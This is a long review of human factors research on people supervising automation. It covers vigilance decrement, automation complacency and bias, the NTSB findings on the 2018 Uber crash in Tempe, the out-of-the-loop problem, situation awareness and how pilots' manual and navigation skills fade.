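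People responded more slowly after long waits. The published estimate implies a difference of about a quarter of a second between the shortest and longest waits. Before these slower responses, their eyes made fewer jumps and rested longer on each spot. As the session went on, by contrast, people blinked more often and for longer, and their eyes rested on each spot for less time. Their eyelids also seemed to droop, but this result became uncertain once the analysis allowed for differences between individuals.

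Responses did not become slower or less accurate as the session went on. This is weaker evidence against a vigilance decrement than it seems, because Ficarella and colleagues left out the trials in which a participant gave no answer, about 10% by their count. Those trials include the missed changes, which are what Mackworth counted. "Accuracy" here means judging a change correctly after responding to it. The changes also came about every 35 seconds on average, much more often than most supervisors have to act, and the break may have refreshed people.

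The researchers also assumed that long waits made people disengage and did not ask them what they were thinking. People may instead have been less ready to press a key. Eye movements are also not yet much use as a warning system. Using them alone, a computer could predict whether a response would be fast or slow 56% of the time at best, compared with 50% by guessing. The study is valuable because it separates the effect of long waits from that of fatigue. An operator can drift off within a minute and a half while still fresh, and limiting the length of the watch would not prevent this.

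### Is the decrement a product of the laboratory?

Mackworth's participants watched a meaningless pointer with nothing at stake and nothing else to do. Klein and Feltmate concede that much of the research since has "a degree of unreality", partly because researchers need enough false alarms to calculate sensitivity. Harry Jerison recalled being advised to change his experiments to produce more false alarms. He objected that this might remove what he wanted to study, since people on watch rarely report signals that are not there.

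The Royal Air Force first noticed the problem outside the laboratory, and Swets's industrial studies found that people grew stricter at real inspection work. In a more realistic test, Johnson and McMenemy had US soldiers stand in a foxhole for three hours, watching a lifelike scene for pop-up silhouettes of enemy troops and firing a simulated rifle at them. The soldiers became slower to detect the targets and went from feeling vigorous to tired. Johnson and McMenemy recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less.

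Incident reports are harder to interpret. Gouraud and colleagues cite an analysis of reports to NASA's aviation safety database, in which 77% of the incidents with suspected over-reliance on automation involved a probable failure of vigilance. But a "failure of vigilance" there means little more than that someone missed something they should have noticed. The captain of flight 006 missed the bank after almost ten hours in the air, but he was busy with the engine and the airspeed at the time. In other cases, people fail to check because they are complacent about a reliable machine. A count that includes all of these cases cannot show how often people miss things because they have been watching too long.

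The best evidence that real work differs from laboratory tasks comes from displays that resemble real work more closely. Adams's observers, who had many sources to watch, performed steadily for hours. Real operators also talk, move about and do other jobs, and many of the signals they watch for last longer than a skipped step.

But laboratory tasks may also make monitoring look easier than it is. Detection gets worse as signals get rarer, and Mackworth's pointer skipped 36 times an hour, while Gouraud and colleagues describe systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use. Laboratory volunteers are also usually rested. In a simulated radar task, detections dropped from 100% to 70% as the time without sleep rose from 6 to 66 hours. Settling the question would require knowing how long each operator had been watching when a real failure went unnoticed, which is hard to study because such failures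 are so rare.

### Half an hour?

In simple laboratory tasks, most of the decline in detection happens within the first half hour, and performance then levels off. Bainbridge's half-hour fairly describes how long that decline takes, but not how long people can monitor effectively. Mackworth's observers went on detecting most of the skips for two hours. Performance also depends heavily on how clear the signal is. In an analysis of 37 studies, Teichner (1972) found that the initial level of detection was among the main influences on later performance.

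The figure is therefore a poor basis for a rule. An operator may miss signals 20 minutes into a watch and still detect others after 40 minutes. Breaks help, as Mackworth showed, but even a fresh operator can miss a signal because it is faint or because their mind has wandered.

Bainbridge argued that nobody should rely on a person alone to catch a rare fault on a quiet display, and that conclusion does not depend on the half-hour figure. The performance of Adams's observers hardly declined at all, but they missed signals from the beginning, so his results support her conclusion as much as Mackworth's do.

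## Why do people stop checking automation that works well?

An alert, skilled operator can still miss a failure because the machine has been working without help and the operator has other tasks to do. This is automation complacency, which means checking a machine less than the task requires. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, quotes an older definition from NASA's aviation incident database, "self-satisfaction" based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Experimenters can measure how much people check, but it is harder to show that they should have checked more.

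### Three jobs at once

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, each person simultaneously steered by hand to stay on a target, managed the fuel, and monitored an automatic routine that checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the person had to catch those.

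For some people, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the unchanging routine caught about a third of the malfunctions it missed, while people whose routine kept changing caught about four-fifths.

Some of the people whose routine never changed had a consistently poor one, so a good record can't be the whole explanation. People may also stop checking a machine because it always behaves the same way, while changes in its performance would give them a reason to look. Failures were also far more common than in a real cockpit. Even at its better setting, the routine missed about one malfunction in eight, which should have reminded people that it could fail.

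People whose only task was monitoring were very good at catching failures, and it made no difference whether the routine's reliability changed.

### Why this is not a vigilance decrement

Long watching doesn't account for the misses, because the people who did nothing but watch did well, even though their job was the dullest and the most like Mackworth's clock. The people who missed failures were busy. The two groups with three jobs also worked for the same length of time, so time on watch can't explain the difference between them.

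A shorter watch may help an operator whose attention is fading, but it does little for one who is handling three tasks and has learned which one seems safe to neglect.

Complacency and the vigilance decrement can still occur together. Complacency took about 20 minutes to appear, by which time most of the vigilance decrement has usually occurred, and a tired person may drop the least rewarding job first. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman made the automation fail only once, either early or late in a session. Fewer people noticed a late failure than an early one, and people with other jobs to do were more likely to miss the failure. A single failure is closer to real work, where years may pass between failures. But by the time of a late failure, people have both watched for longer and seen the automation work for longer, so the experiment can't show how much each contributes.

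Some people may be more prone to complacency than others. Gawron describes an experiment in which Prinzel and colleagues gave 40 students a similar set of three jobs and a questionnaire about their attitudes to automation. Students who scored high on "complacency potential" did worse at monitoring. They also did worse at steering, which suggests that they had not simply shifted their attention there. Complacency scores correlated strongly (0.71) with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice signposts. The complacency questionnaire may therefore measure absent-mindedness as much as trust in machines.

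### Following bad advice

Much automation only gives advice, such as naming a fault or recommending a turn, and leaves the decision to a person. Automation bias means following such advice, or failing to act because none was given, without checking other evidence. Researchers call the first mistake a commission error and the second an omission error.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that both depend largely on where people direct their attention. In their view, people giving the computer too much credit when they weigh the evidence is only part of the explanation. They found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. They concluded that practice alone does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

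Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested the idea in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* by recording what people looked at before they followed wrong advice. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a valve leaked, a sensor malfunctioned or something else went wrong, an alarm came on and the student had to order the right repair. Meanwhile, the students had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to an icon that appeared at random.

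A quarter of the students worked without help throughout. The others had an aid that named the fault, and some versions of it also proposed or carried out the repair. Students could check the aid's diagnosis by clicking on gauges, which each stayed visible for ten seconds. Most faults took two to four readings to confirm. The researchers told the students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnosis before ordering a repair.

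A diagnostic aid was right about 18 faults in a row. Students who used it made almost no mistakes, while those working by hand got about 91% right. The aid then misdiagnosed a fault, and 18 of the 42 students with an aid accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without one, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Most of the 18 were still checking the aid. Eleven had opened every gauge they needed to see that it was wrong, and only seven had skipped a necessary reading. Throughout the session, the students with an aid looked at more than 90% of the necessary readings. They cut back only on readings that were useful but not essential, which is a sensible way to save effort.

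The students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it spent the same time as usual. Manzey and colleagues concluded that the students who missed it had looked at the readings without taking them in. The timing alone does not prove this, because the other students may have looked longer only after noticing something odd.

A second experiment, with 88 students, tested this more directly. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. This time, eleven students followed the bad advice. Six had not checked everything. Four had opened all the necessary gauges but could not correctly report what they had seen. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

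Three of the four who misreported the readings said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. The flow would have been normal if the aid had been right. They may have seen what they expected, or misremembered the reading after accepting the diagnosis. Either way, very few of these errors came from someone weighing the evidence and then choosing to trust the aid, which supports Parasuraman and Manzey's view. Four people are limited evidence for a theory, though the results from the eleven in the first experiment also support it.

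This makes checking hard to measure in a real workplace. A log would show that those eleven students had done everything required of them, as it would for someone who approves an AI agent's requests without reading them.

Pilots make these errors as well as students. Manzey and colleagues cite a study in which Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. The aid improved their decisions when it was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than pilots without any aid, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

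### The first failure

Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, argues that people handle automation's first failure particularly badly because they do not expect it at all. He describes an experiment by Trapsilawati and colleagues in which 48 people who had worked in air traffic control used a computer aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks in which every recommendation was sound, the aid directed one aircraft into the path of another. The participants resolved fewer conflicts on that first failure than when the aid was right.

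That comparison shows that a first failure is harmful, but not that it is worse than a second. Manzey and colleagues compared the two in their second experiment. The aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session and gave all of them one at the end. Nine of the 44 students seeing their first failure followed the wrong advice at the end, compared with two of the 44 who had already seen the aid fail.

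One early failure had a lasting effect on how much people checked. Among the students who worked through the longer session, those who had seen a failure looked at 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. Their trust fell sharply after the failure and recovered slowly as the aid gave correct diagnoses, but they kept checking as carefully as before. This also supports letting trainees see automation fail. It partly conflicts with Parasuraman and Manzey's view that training does not prevent automation bias, unless experiencing a failure works differently from a warning, which clearly wasn't enough in the first experiment.

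The length of the aid's good record had no statistically significant effect on whether students followed its wrong advice. Among students who had not seen the aid fail before, six of 22 followed the wrong advice after five correct diagnoses and three of 22 did so after twenty, the opposite of the expected direction. The result shows that people can become uncritical very quickly. A long record could still be harmful, because a few hours in a laboratory can hardly reproduce years of faultless service.

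Some people keep relying on automation after it fails. Gawron describes experiments by Riley in which people could choose whether to let a computer sort letters from numbers. The share of students who used it did not drop after the computer failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using it the whole time it was failing.

### How often should a person check?

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that nobody can show that an operator is complacent without first saying how often the operator should check. Missing a failure does not prove complacency, because an operator with three jobs cannot watch one display all the time, and even one who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. Moray and Inagaki would call an operator complacent only for checking less often than the best strategy requires. An operator who checks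 more often than that is too sceptical and neglects other work.

This is a serious problem for the 1993 flight simulation. The people with the unchanging routine caught fewer failures, but this does not show how much either group should have checked. Perhaps the people with the changing routine checked too much. The same objection applies to flight 006, which Wickens counts as a case of complacency. The captain was watching the airspeed closely, and we can't call him complacent without saying how much of that attention belonged on the other instruments.

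To address the objection, Manzey and colleagues worked out in advance which readings were necessary to confirm each diagnosis. This gives a standard for what counts as a complete check, but whether a complete check is worth doing every time still depends on how much effort it takes and what it might prevent.

Suppose a check takes 1 unit of effort, a missed failure leads to 1,000 units of extra effort, and a check always catches the failure. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of failure is more than 1 in 1,000.

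| Chance of failure | Expected loss without a check | Cost of a check | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 | Breaks even |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 | No |

In the last row, an operator who always checks spends 10,000 units for each failure caught, to avoid a loss of 1,000. An operator who never checks will eventually miss a failure, and the investigation may well blame complacency, but skipping the checks was the better policy. The students in the life-support experiment behaved roughly in line with this reasoning. They made 97.6% of the necessary checks when a fault needed only two readings to confirm, but 91.1% when they also had to try out changes to the system, which took more effort.

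The example assumes the operator knows the failure rate, which is seldom true. Suppose the machine has worked 100 times in a row. A machine that fails once in 10,000 uses would nearly always do this, but one that fails once in 100 uses would also do it about 37% of the time. The operator cannot tell from those 100 uses which machine it is, although the right policy is different for each. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below the break-even point of 1 in 1,000, the operator would need about 3,000 consecutive uses without a failure. Even then, the evidence only covers the conditions in which the machine has been used. An average of 1 in 10,000 can include a few situations, such as an unusual obstacle at night, in which the machine fails far more often.

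The operator who skips a check may also bear little of the resulting loss. If the operator suffers only a hundredth of the harm, he or she loses 10 units from a missed failure instead of 1,000. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, the operator then expects to lose 0.1 units by not checking, and has no selfish reason to spend 1 unit of effort on a check. The expected loss for everyone together is still 10 units.

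The assumption that a check always works is also wrong, as the eleven students with all the right gauges open showed. If a check catches only half of the failures, checking is worthwhile only when the chance of failure is above 1 in 500. But regular checks can also keep the operator familiar with the process, a benefit the example leaves out. So Moray and Inagaki are right that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency, but operators who check very little haven't necessarily worked out that this is best.

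### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over if the automation failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the timing.

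| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 19 minutes | The automated system begins driving |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detects the pedestrian |
| 1.2 seconds | The system recognises that a collision is imminent |
| About 1 second | The operator looks back at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator begins to steer left |

The figure of 1.2 seconds comes from the trade publication Smart Cities Dive, which summarised the investigation. The system kept reclassifying the object it had detected, so it could not predict her path. Uber had designed it not to brake hard in an emergency like this one, and relied on the operator to step in.

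A camera inside the car showed that the operator had been looking away from the road for a long time, toward the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone at the start of the trip. According to Fortune (2019), she was watching a video. When she looked up, the pedestrian was about 20 metres away, a distance a car covers in about a second at 45 mph. The car was going 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

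The Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It ruled out fatigue, intoxication and inexperience with the system. Moray and Inagaki's objection is weaker here than in the laboratory because Uber was still developing the system and expected it to fail, a failure could kill someone, and watching the road was the operator's main job. No plausible weighing of risks and benefits would justify looking at a phone for long stretches.

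It is less certain that the automation caused the distraction. People also look at their phones while driving ordinary cars, and we cannot tell from a single crash what this operator would have done without the automation. She was also on her second lap of a set test route, so boredom may have played a part. But in an ordinary car, someone who looks down for too long drifts out of the lane and gets a warning. Here the car kept steering, so she had no sign that she was looking away for too long until the crash.

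The Board also blamed the company. Uber's self-driving unit had not assessed the risks properly, did not supervise its operators effectively, and had no adequate means of dealing with their complacency. It had switched off the Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. According to Fortune, the unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan, and less than five months before the crash it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Cruise, a rival, used two people in each of its test cars.

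These decisions left one person as the main protection against a system Uber knew was unfinished. The company could have reviewed the camera footage to see whether its operators were watching the road. It could have found out before any failure, because an operator who looks at a phone does so on the many trips when nothing goes wrong.

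## What does an operator lose by watching instead of controlling?

The operator in Tempe was not watching the road, but even someone who watches a process closely may know less about it than the person who controls it. Researchers have tested this by giving people similar displays and faults and varying whether they control the process or only watch it.

### Controllers against monitors

Two early experiments gave opposite results. In 1969, Young asked people to detect sudden changes in how a system responded to its controls. Those who only watched took two to five times as long as those at the controls. They were watching the results of another person's steering, not an autopilot's. In 1975, Ephrath had people fly or monitor a simulated landing, and those monitoring missed fewer failures and detected them sooner. He thought the people flying did worse largely because they were busier.

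Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, tried to explain the disagreement. They reasoned that to detect a fault, a person needs an idea of how the system normally behaves and information about how it is behaving now, and that people at the controls should have an advantage in both. Operators who are controlling the system know what they have just done to it, so they know what ought to happen next. They can also feel their hand movements through proprioception. If they have to move the stick faster than usual to get the same result, something has changed.

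But controlling can also hide a fault. Skilled controllers adapt to the change, sometimes without noticing, so the display still looks normal. They can then detect the fault only through what their hands feel, and people tend to be less sensitive to what they feel than to what they see when the two conflict. Steering also takes effort that could go into looking for faults. Wickens and Kessel therefore could not predict which group would do better.

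The captain of flight 006 had neither advantage, because the autopilot did the adapting and his hands were off the wheel.

In the experiment, five students in basic flight training either used a stick to keep a cursor on a moving target or watched an autopilot do it. The researchers adjusted the autopilot until its average error matched each student's own. The stick normally controlled mainly the cursor's speed, but after a failure it controlled mainly the acceleration, which made the cursor harder to control. The students pulled a trigger when they noticed the change. If they did not pull it within six seconds, the system went back to normal. They practised for two days, then faced about 30 failures in each condition over the next three days.

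All five students detected failures faster when they were controlling. But they also detected fewer of them, as these results from the trials without any extra task show:

| Student | Failures detected, controlling | Failures detected, monitoring | False alarms, controlling | False alarms, monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C.W. | 41% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
| E.L. | 77% | 83% | 5% | 12% |
| R.S. | 47% | 53% | 27% | 28% |
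| T.O. | 27% | 53% | 11% | 12% |
| M.A. | 50% | 83% | 8% | 6% |
| Average | 48% | 69% | 12% | 14% |

Wickens and Kessel measured accuracy by combining detections with false alarms, and described the controllers as "only slightly less accurate" than the monitors. That seems to understate the gap, since the monitors caught 69% of the failures and the controllers 48%. Wickens and Kessel also noted that most of the difference looked like a trade of accuracy for speed, which would mean neither role was clearly better.

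The monitors had one advantage in this task, because their autopilot did not adapt to the failure and the cursor visibly strayed from the target. The students at the controls did adapt, which kept the cursor closer to the target and gave them less visible evidence of the failure. Missing a failure may matter less when the operator is already correcting for it, but an operator who does not notice a fault will not look for its cause.

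### Monitors who have never controlled

The same five students did both jobs, so they may have used what they learned at the controls when they monitored. Wickens and Kessel predicted that controllers would have a larger advantage if different people did the two jobs.

Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, tested this with 18 people who either controlled or monitored a system. This time, the controllers were faster and more accurate at detecting failures. Controlling the system first also made people better at monitoring it later, but monitoring it first didn't improve their performance when they later controlled it.

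So the monitors in the first experiment may have done so well because they had also been controllers. Bainbridge had a similar worry over a much longer timescale: that automated plants were relying on operators who had once run them by hand. The transfer experiment supports her view of how people acquire the skill, but it cannot show how long the benefit lasts once they stop controlling.

### Was it the feel of the stick?

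Wickens and Kessel attributed the controllers' speed in detecting failures to the feel of their own movements. Students moved the stick faster after a failure, so they had this information available. When they were controlling, their detections also accumulated quickly for the first second or so and then more slowly, as if they had used up one source of evidence and were left with a weaker one. Their detections showed no such change in pace when they were monitoring.

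This evidence is indirect. The error on the screen was the best predictor of how quickly students responded in both roles, and hand speed added only a little to the prediction (partial correlation −0.17). A stronger test would have removed the feel of the control while leaving the person in control, for example by using a stick that responds to pressure but barely moves.

The explanation does fit the conflict between Young and Ephrath. Young changed how the system responded, so people had to move the controls in a new way. Ephrath's failures pushed the aircraft gradually off its path, and correcting for that might not feel unusual. Workload explains the conflict less well. When Wickens and Kessel added a second task for the other hand, detection got worse in both roles, but the controllers were still faster than the monitors. Ephrath and Curry also concluded in 1977 that being in control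 affected detection separately from workload.

If the advantage comes only from the feel of the controls, designers could restore some of it to an operator who is watching, for example by making the autopilot's movements easier to see or feel. But we could then infer little from the advantage about refinery operators or air traffic controllers, whose work consists mostly of decisions. Their loss from watching would have to come from something else.

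### Endsley and Kiris

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to make or recommend decisions as a specialist would. They compared levels of control, meaning how much of the decision was left to the person, and then had the expert system fail.

In their abstract, they list three possible reasons why a person's situation awareness might fall under automation:

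- The person pays less attention, through a vigilance decrement or complacency.
- The person gets different feedback from the system.
- The person shifts from active to passive processing of information.

Kaber and Endsley describe a passive information processor, who follows someone else's decisions instead of working them out. An active processor plans, chooses between options and carries out the choice. Someone who has been driven to a friend's house ten times may still be unable to find the way, even if they looked out of the window throughout, because they never had to decide where to turn.

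After the expert system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. How much awareness they lost depended largely on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift to passive processing was the most likely cause of this loss.

People with more control lost less awareness, which supports this conclusion. If they had lost awareness simply because they had been at the task too long, the amount of control should have made no difference. Bainbridge's furnace operators also support it, because they seemed to build their picture of the plant by making decisions.

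People who have less control also have less to do, so they may get bored sooner, and they have more reason to leave things to the machine. Reducing control therefore encourages inattention and complacency as well as passive processing. Short sessions would help rule out fatigue but not complacency. In the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, some students accepted a wrong diagnosis after only five correct ones.

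That experiment also shows how hard the two explanations are to separate. The students who opened every necessary gauge and still accepted the wrong diagnosis may have been complacent, but passive processing would explain their error just as well. The explanations differ mainly in what should help. A warning or an early experience of failure might make complacent people pay proper attention. People who have lost track because they are not making the decisions need to make some of them, however carefully they are watching.

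It is also uncertain whether low awareness made people slow. Taking away control could have reduced their awareness and, separately, left them out of practice at choosing a route. Low awareness and slow decisions would then occur together even if neither caused the other. To test this, an experimenter could fully brief some of the people who had only been monitoring at the moment of failure. If they then decided as quickly as people who had been in control, missing knowledge was what slowed the people who weren't briefed.

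The study also measured only part of the out-of-the-loop problem. It measured how quickly people made decisions after the expert system had failed, not whether they would notice a subtle fault while the system still seemed to be working. Because it used one navigation task and one kind of failure, it cannot show how large the effect would be in a cockpit or a control room, where operators have years of experience and many other sources of information.

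### When less work helps

Automation improved the students' comprehension in the box game that Kaber and Endsley used, which seems to contradict this result. The lighter workload may explain the improvement, since the game had more boxes than anyone could eliminate.

A more recent experiment supports that explanation. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), people operated unmanned vehicles on an inspection task, and their situation awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose.

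Automation can therefore improve awareness by freeing people to look around and think, and reduce it by taking away decisions that would have kept them informed. Overloaded operators may gain more awareness than they lose, but those who already had time to spare have little to gain. This would explain why the box game and the navigation task gave different results, although nobody has compared the two tasks in a single experiment at the same workload.

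How a person monitors may also matter. Idaszak and Hulin (1989) argued that operators who monitor passively cannot easily switch from routine scanning to detecting and diagnosing a fault. On this view, an operator who keeps predicting what the process will do next while monitoring it is doing part of a controller's mental work.

### Watching people instead of machines

An operator can become passive without any automation, as Young's monitors did. Air traffic controllers could become passive under free flight, a proposal to let pilots choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. Controllers would then watch the pilots' decisions. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), losing authority to pilots may have the same consequences for the design of a controller's workstation as losing it to a computer.

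According to the Council, controllers are poor at detecting rare, unexpected events, tend to see what they expect, and have trouble working out where several aircraft will be in a few minutes. They are much better at solving problems, including ones that need creativity, provided that the information is accurate and remains visible. A controller who only watches traffic therefore relies more on the weaker abilities and does less problem solving.

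Operators who watch a machine may also become less attentive to errors. Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2022), in *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, cite earlier work in which a brain response to errors, linked to attention, was weaker when a machine made the error than when a person did. They suggest that complacency may weaken this response. In their experiment, 18 people supervised a simulated aircraft that chose the wrong way around obstacles 40% of the time. The simulation froze after each choice until the person had judged it, so participants had to think about every decision, which few real supervisors do. Nobody flew the aircraft by hand, so the study can't measure what people lose by supervising instead of flying.

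### Does "loss of situation awareness" explain anything?

*Human factors and folk models* (Dekker and Hollnagel, 2004) objects to explaining errors this way. It argues that human factors research relies on "folk models", everyday ideas about the mind that sound like science. It says that these models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea down into things people can measure, that no observation could prove them wrong, and that people soon apply them to situations they were never meant to cover.

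Dekker and Hollnagel's main example was complacency, but critics have made the same case against situation awareness. Suppose an investigator says that the captain of flight 006 missed the bank because he had lost situation awareness. If the only evidence for that loss is that he missed the bank, the explanation is circular, as John Flach warned in the 1990s. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to spend less time on inferred states of mind and more on what people do.

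Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that situation awareness, mental workload and trust are supported by a large body of experiments. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily responses and people's own ratings, and can model them on a computer. They also distinguished awareness from performance, since someone can understand a situation and still handle it badly, or do well by luck. In a separate 2008 review, *Situation Awareness*, Wickens called the concept "viable and important".

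The reply is convincing for experiments that measure awareness separately from the error. Before anything has gone wrong, a researcher using SAGAT asks people what they know, so a low score does not depend on a later mistake. The scores can also contradict the usual account, as they did in the box game, which shows that the concept is falsifiable.

The criticism is much stronger for accident reports, because nobody could pause flight 006, as researchers pause a simulator, and ask the captain for his bank angle. An investigator can establish what the instruments showed, where the crew said they were looking and what they did, and those facts explain most of what happened. Saying that the captain "lost situation awareness" summarizes the facts but doesn't explain them further. The phrase can also do harm. In a 2015 article, Dekker objected that investigations, court cases and inquests now accuse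 people of losing situation awareness, as if they had a duty to keep it.

*Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to that article, defends the concept by arguing that situation awareness is lost by systems, not people. This view has some advantages for flight 006. The first officer had noticed the bank, so the useful question is why that information did not reach the captain in time. A better alarm or a different division of the crew's work might solve the problem. But research on individuals is still needed, because it matters whether a person who has been watching for an hour can understand the information when it arrives.

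### What SAGAT can and cannot settle

Researchers can use SAGAT to test whether automation reduces awareness in a particular task. It can show whether people who monitor know less about the situation than people who control, and whether they failed to see something or failed to understand it.

Awareness scores depend on which questions the researcher asks. An operator who is monitoring a tank may not know its exact temperature but may know that it is rising too fast. If the questions cover only current readings, that operator will look less aware than they are.

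Blanking the displays means the test also partly measures memory. A pilot who cannot recall the altitude may be able to find it in a second on a working instrument, and may have been right not to memorise it. Another pilot may remember every reading but not see that together they indicate trouble. Questions about comprehension and projection are meant to detect this problem, and they are usually more informative than questions about single values.

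Even a well-chosen set of questions can show only that two groups differ in what they know, not that the difference made one group slower after a failure. To test for that effect, researchers would have to change what people know while keeping their control the same, as in the briefing test suggested for the navigation task.

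## How quickly do unused skills fade?

An operator who knows exactly what a process is doing may still be unable to run it. Bainbridge expected skill to fade once people stopped using it. A pilot who takes over from an autopilot needs several skills, which seem to fade at different rates: keeping the aircraft steady, carrying out procedures such as tuning a radio beacon, and working out where the aircraft is, what has failed and what to do next.

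### Hands, procedures and thinking

In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) summarises the results. Pilots who had learned to scan the instruments and handle the controls well could still do both. But the pilots as a group had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of which steps they had done, picturing the aircraft's position, calculating in their heads and recognising abnormal situations.

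Mengelkoch and his colleagues advised pilots to practice controlling the aircraft by hand occasionally and to practice other flying skills more often, no matter how well they had once learned them. Casner and colleagues see this advice reflected in today's rules. A pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years may still fly by visual rules without passengers, but flying by instrument rules requires having done so within the past six months.

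Feedback is one likely reason for the difference. A rusty pilot who pulls back too hard sees the nose rise too far, corrects it within a second or two, and partly relearns the skill while using it. A pilot who forgets a step in a procedure, however, may see no sign of the mistake for several minutes. Diagnosis and planning also depend on facts that change with every flight, so they are harder to make habitual than steering.

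These results partly conflict with Bainbridge, who expected the feel for a control to deteriorate most. But the plants she studied respond much more slowly than an aircraft, so their operators get less help from feedback.

### Flying a 747 without the computer

Airline pilots fly regularly, but they supervise automation that does the work, and sometimes they switch it off to practise. To find out how this affects their skills, Casner and colleagues put 16 volunteer Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of 17,844 flying hours, through about five hours of simulator tests.

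The pilots still handled the aircraft fairly well when they flew part of the route without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. Only two of them said they ever practised this way. During the arrival, they missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The pilots controlled speed worst when they steered by hand but kept the flight director and automatic throttle on. After abandoning a landing, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds with these aids on and only 2 of 32 without them. Faded hand-flying skills can't explain why they did better without the aids. Casner and colleagues suspected that similar errors earlier in the flight came from the automatic throttle, or from pilots misunderstanding how it behaves when the autopilot is off.

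The pilots did much worse at navigation, where they had to follow the route using radio beacons instead of the flight computer. None of them still practised this. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, so they remembered how to operate the equipment, but only one completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing, three descended below the published minimum altitude, and four failed to begin a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart.

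Most of the serious errors happened because pilots did not check the chart, work out the aircraft's position or decide what came next. Casner told the news service Inside Science that keeping up this mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work". The pilots therefore seem to have retained the procedure for tuning a beacon better than these thinking skills, but that procedure is short, and they might have retained a longer one less well.

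The researchers also switched off the warnings that normally identify instrument faults, then introduced three faults. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots noticed something wrong, but 12 still strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude. When the heading indicator was wrong, 15 noticed but only nine worked out why. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, but only five added thrust, and half the pilots set off the warning at least four times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few faults.

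It is less certain that these pilots had lost a skill. Casner and colleagues tested them only once and did not compare them with pilots who still navigated by beacon. All 16 reported considerable training in beacon navigation, so they had presumably been competent at some point. But the test was difficult, with an unfamiliar airport and a copilot told not to point out mistakes, so some pilots in full practice might have made errors too.

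Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the flight when the automation is on gradually lose the ability to fly without it. But some pilots may just have been distracted that day, and a sample of 16 is too small to distinguish the two explanations.

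### Short-haul and long-haul crews

Long-haul pilots make few landings, so they should show the effects of disuse most clearly. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) compared long-haul captains with short-haul first officers at a large European airline. They chose the pilots at random because volunteers tend to be more skilled. On a simulated night approach to Munich, the pilots lost the autopilot and flight director and had to land by hand.

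| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 50 | 30 |
| Average flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Years since flight school | 24.6 | 4.5 |
| Exceeded licensing limits | 7 of 27 | 2 of 30 |

The captains' typical deviation from the ideal path was more than twice as large, sideways and vertically. Only nine pilots exceeded the limits, so the difference between the groups in how many did so could be chance, but the difference in accuracy is too large for that.

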